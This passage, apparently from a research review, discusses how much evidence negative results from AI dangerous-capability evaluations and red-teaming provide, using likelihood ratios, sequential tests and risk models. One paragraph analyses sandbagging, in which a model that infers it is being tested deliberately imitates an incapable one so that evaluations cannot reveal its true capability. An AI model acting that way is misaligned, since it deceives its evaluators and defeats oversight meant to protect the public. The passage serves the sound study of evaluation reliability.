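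Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result lowers the odds by less than half if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

These figures compare two models that both sometimes produce harm. To compare a capable model with one that can never produce it, set pₛ to zero. At an elevated rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is then 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, for 520 prompts and below 0.01 for 5,000. In this comparison, a clean result is almost no evidence only when harm is much rarer than one in n, and not, as Kaur writes, however many prompts there are.

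Kaur also concludes, correctly, that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output, but both results are evidence of safety. A model with the elevated rate would produce about five harmful outputs, and one with the acceptable rate two or three, so a single harmful output favours the acceptable rate. When the elevated rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000, a single harmful output is evidence against the model's safety. Below about 1.3 in 1,000, it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

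The formula also applies to expert red-teaming if we replace the harm rates with the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model (q₁) and an acceptable one (q₀). These correspond to sensitivity and one minus specificity. Kaur's illustrative figures show why the success rate alone is a poor guide:

| Campaign | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio of one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
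| Separates the hypotheses well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Separates them poorly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Does not separate them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

All three campaigns break an unsafe model 90% of the time. But one failure of the first campaign is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A failure of the last is no evidence of safety, because that campaign usually breaks any model, safe or unsafe, and fails only by bad luck.

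How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 20, the odds must be at most 0.05. In the three-method example, three negatives meet that limit if the methods are independent (odds of 0.013), but not if they have the shared blind spot (odds of 0.18). If L is above 6, no number of further negatives from methods with that blind spot could justify release.

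Deliberate underperformance can create the same kind of limit. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested. The test results then depend on the model's true state only through that policy, so they cannot reveal more about the state than the policy would (the data processing inequality). Suppose a capable model imitates an incapable one in a quarter of cases. Even an evaluator who learned that the model was following the "look incapable" policy could only multiply the odds that the model is capable by 0.25. Combining prompting, scaffolding and red-teaming cannot lower the odds further if the same policy governs the model's behaviour in all of them.

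### Testing whether a success rate is below a threshold

An evaluator can test whether the model's success rate is below a threshold p₀ instead of calculating the probability that a capability is present. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop such a test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least p₀, so a model passes only if the evaluator finds evidence against the capability, not merely because the evaluation was small.

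If all n runs fail, the p-value is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. With a threshold p₀ of 1%, 299 failures bring the p-value below 0.05. A hundred failures would not be enough, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

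The evaluator can also save runs by checking the results along the way. The sequential probability ratio test adds up the evidence after each run and stops when it is strong enough in either direction. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives its formula. After n runs with S successes, the score is

S log(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₁ is a rate that the evaluator would consider safe. Take p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.1% and a 5% limit on each kind of error. The test concludes that the rate is low after 326 straight failures, and each success sets it back by about 254 runs. A model whose true rate is 0.1% needs about 410 runs on average. A fixed plan would need 628, with at most two successes allowed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

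Testing several capabilities at once requires a stricter standard for each. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error limit by the number of tests, ten capabilities would need 528 straight failures each instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks. Their concern applies to studies whose null hypothesis is that the AI provides no dangerous help, because a stricter standard then makes danger harder to establish. For those studies, they recommend equivalence tests, which require evidence that any effect is within limits set in advance. The concern doesn't apply to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, where a stricter standard makes safety harder to establish.

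Like any repetition of one method, these tests deal with chance misses but take the elicitation as given. Allowing for a probability s that the set-up hides the capability completely, a model that could otherwise succeed at rate p₀ fails every run with probability

s + (1 − s)(1 − p₀)ⁿ

This can never be less than s, so if s is 10%, no number of runs can bring the error rate down to 5%. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, addresses the related problem of when tests on some tasks support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They find that the number of samples required for tests across several environments depends on how much the environments differ.

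Veterinary scientists face a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the standard approach in a review of methods for this task. It assumes that the disease is present at some low prevalence p\* and calculates the probability of detecting at least one case among n animals:

1 − (1 − p\* × Se)ⁿ

Including the sensitivity, Se, raises the number of tests required. For p\* = 1%, a perfect test needs 299 negative animals for 95% confidence, but a test with sensitivity 0.6 needs 498. Meletis and colleagues point out that a disease-free population provides no information about how often a test misses the disease, so the sensitivity has to come from another source. Likewise, an AI evaluation with only negative results provides no information about how often it misses the capability.

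### What should an evaluator report?

A useful report of a negative result would give the estimate assuming independent misses, show how it changes with the rate of shared misses, and include the evidence for the chosen range. In the three-method example, the limit of 9.5% comes from 30 known positives with no shared misses. The limit of 27.6% also allows for the possibility that a fifth of natural capabilities are unlike any of the known positives and are missed by every method.

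| Share of capabilities that all three methods miss | Method 1's false-negative rate | Probability of the capability after three negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (independent errors) | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Up to 9.5% | 0.40–0.45 | 0.013–0.054 |
| Up to 27.6% | 0.40–0.58 | 0.013–0.21 |
| No limit | 0.40–0.79 | 0.013–1 |

The low end of each range assumes that the methods miss capabilities independently, and the high end assumes the largest blind spot that fits both the results and the limit. The true values could fall below these ranges if each method tended to find what the others missed. A reader who doubts that the known positives are representative can use the third row instead of the second.

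The nuclear industry offers a precedent for justifying such a range. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* lets analysts set upper and lower limits for the shares of failures that affect several components, then uses these to calculate limits for the failure rates. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a checklist in which analysts grade a system on eight factors, add up the points and divide by 51,000 to get the beta factor, which ranges from 0.001 for the best grades to 0.3 for the worst. People evaluating AI models could similarly grade their methods on whether they share prompts, tools, graders or a reliance on the model's cooperation. But nobody has calibrated such a checklist for AI, so the points would at first be little more than guesses.

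The report should also include enough detail for others to recalculate the evidence. Kaur's template includes the unit of testing, the exact counts, the correlation between related trials, the success rates against capable and acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. In that result, from the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic counted four of 328 prompts as harmful. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

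The report should also state the prior probability. A prevalence of 0.3 may suit an average case, but the prior for a new frontier model might be 0.7. Three negative results would then lower the probability to 6% under independence, or to 39% if a quarter of such capabilities were in the blind spot. AISI similarly advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the level considered dangerous.

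### Using the false-negative rate in a risk model

Risk models estimate how much harm an AI system might cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a cyberattack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts estimate how these quantities depend on a model's benchmark results, giving ranges as well as best guesses. A computer then samples repeatedly from the resulting distributions to get a distribution for the total damage.

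Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate capability evaluations. They expect that if their model allowed for weak elicitation and sandbagging, this source of error would outweigh every other parameter, because it would cause underestimates in all their scenarios at once.

An evaluator can model an attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), such networks avoid false precision because they represent every variable as a probability distribution. The evaluator can therefore add the size of the blind spot as another variable. In each round of the simulation, the computer draws a size from its distribution, calculates the probability that the capability is present despite the negative results, and uses that probability in the attack scenario.

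Suppose the expected damage is $1 billion a year if the model has the capability and zero otherwise. These figures are invented.

| Share of capable cases in the blind spot | Weight | Probability of the capability after three negatives | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.013 | $13 million |
| 25% | 40% | 0.154 | $154 million |
| 40% | 10% | 0.295 | $295 million |

The average is $97 million, nearly eight times the figure under independence, even though independence gets half the weight. The evaluation results cannot change the weights, because those results are equally likely under all three rows. The weights have to come from other evidence, such as known positives. For example, if every joint miss rate seemed equally plausible beforehand and the methods together find all 30 known positives, the updated distribution for the joint miss rate has a mean of 3% and a 95th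 percentile of 9%.

The computer should draw the blind spot's size once per round and use it for every model tested with the same methods. Otherwise, it will treat their misses as unrelated. In the example, the probability that two models with three negatives each both have the capability is 1.8%, but squaring the average probability gives 0.9%. Risk analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation. Deng (2018) notes that using average values usually gives about the right mean when analysts ignore this correlation, but can fail when one uncertain quantity enters the calculation several times.

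Any such distribution will omit some misses because nobody has thought of the technique that would reveal them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes this "completeness" uncertainty from uncertainty about a model's parameters or structure, and its guidance includes monitoring and corrective action to deal with it. Veterinary surveillance likewise updates the probability of freedom from disease over time to allow for new infections. For AI, the equivalent of a new infection is a new elicitation technique. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a way to bring out a capability that current techniques cannot, the 1.3% probability left after three negative results grows to about 6% within a year.
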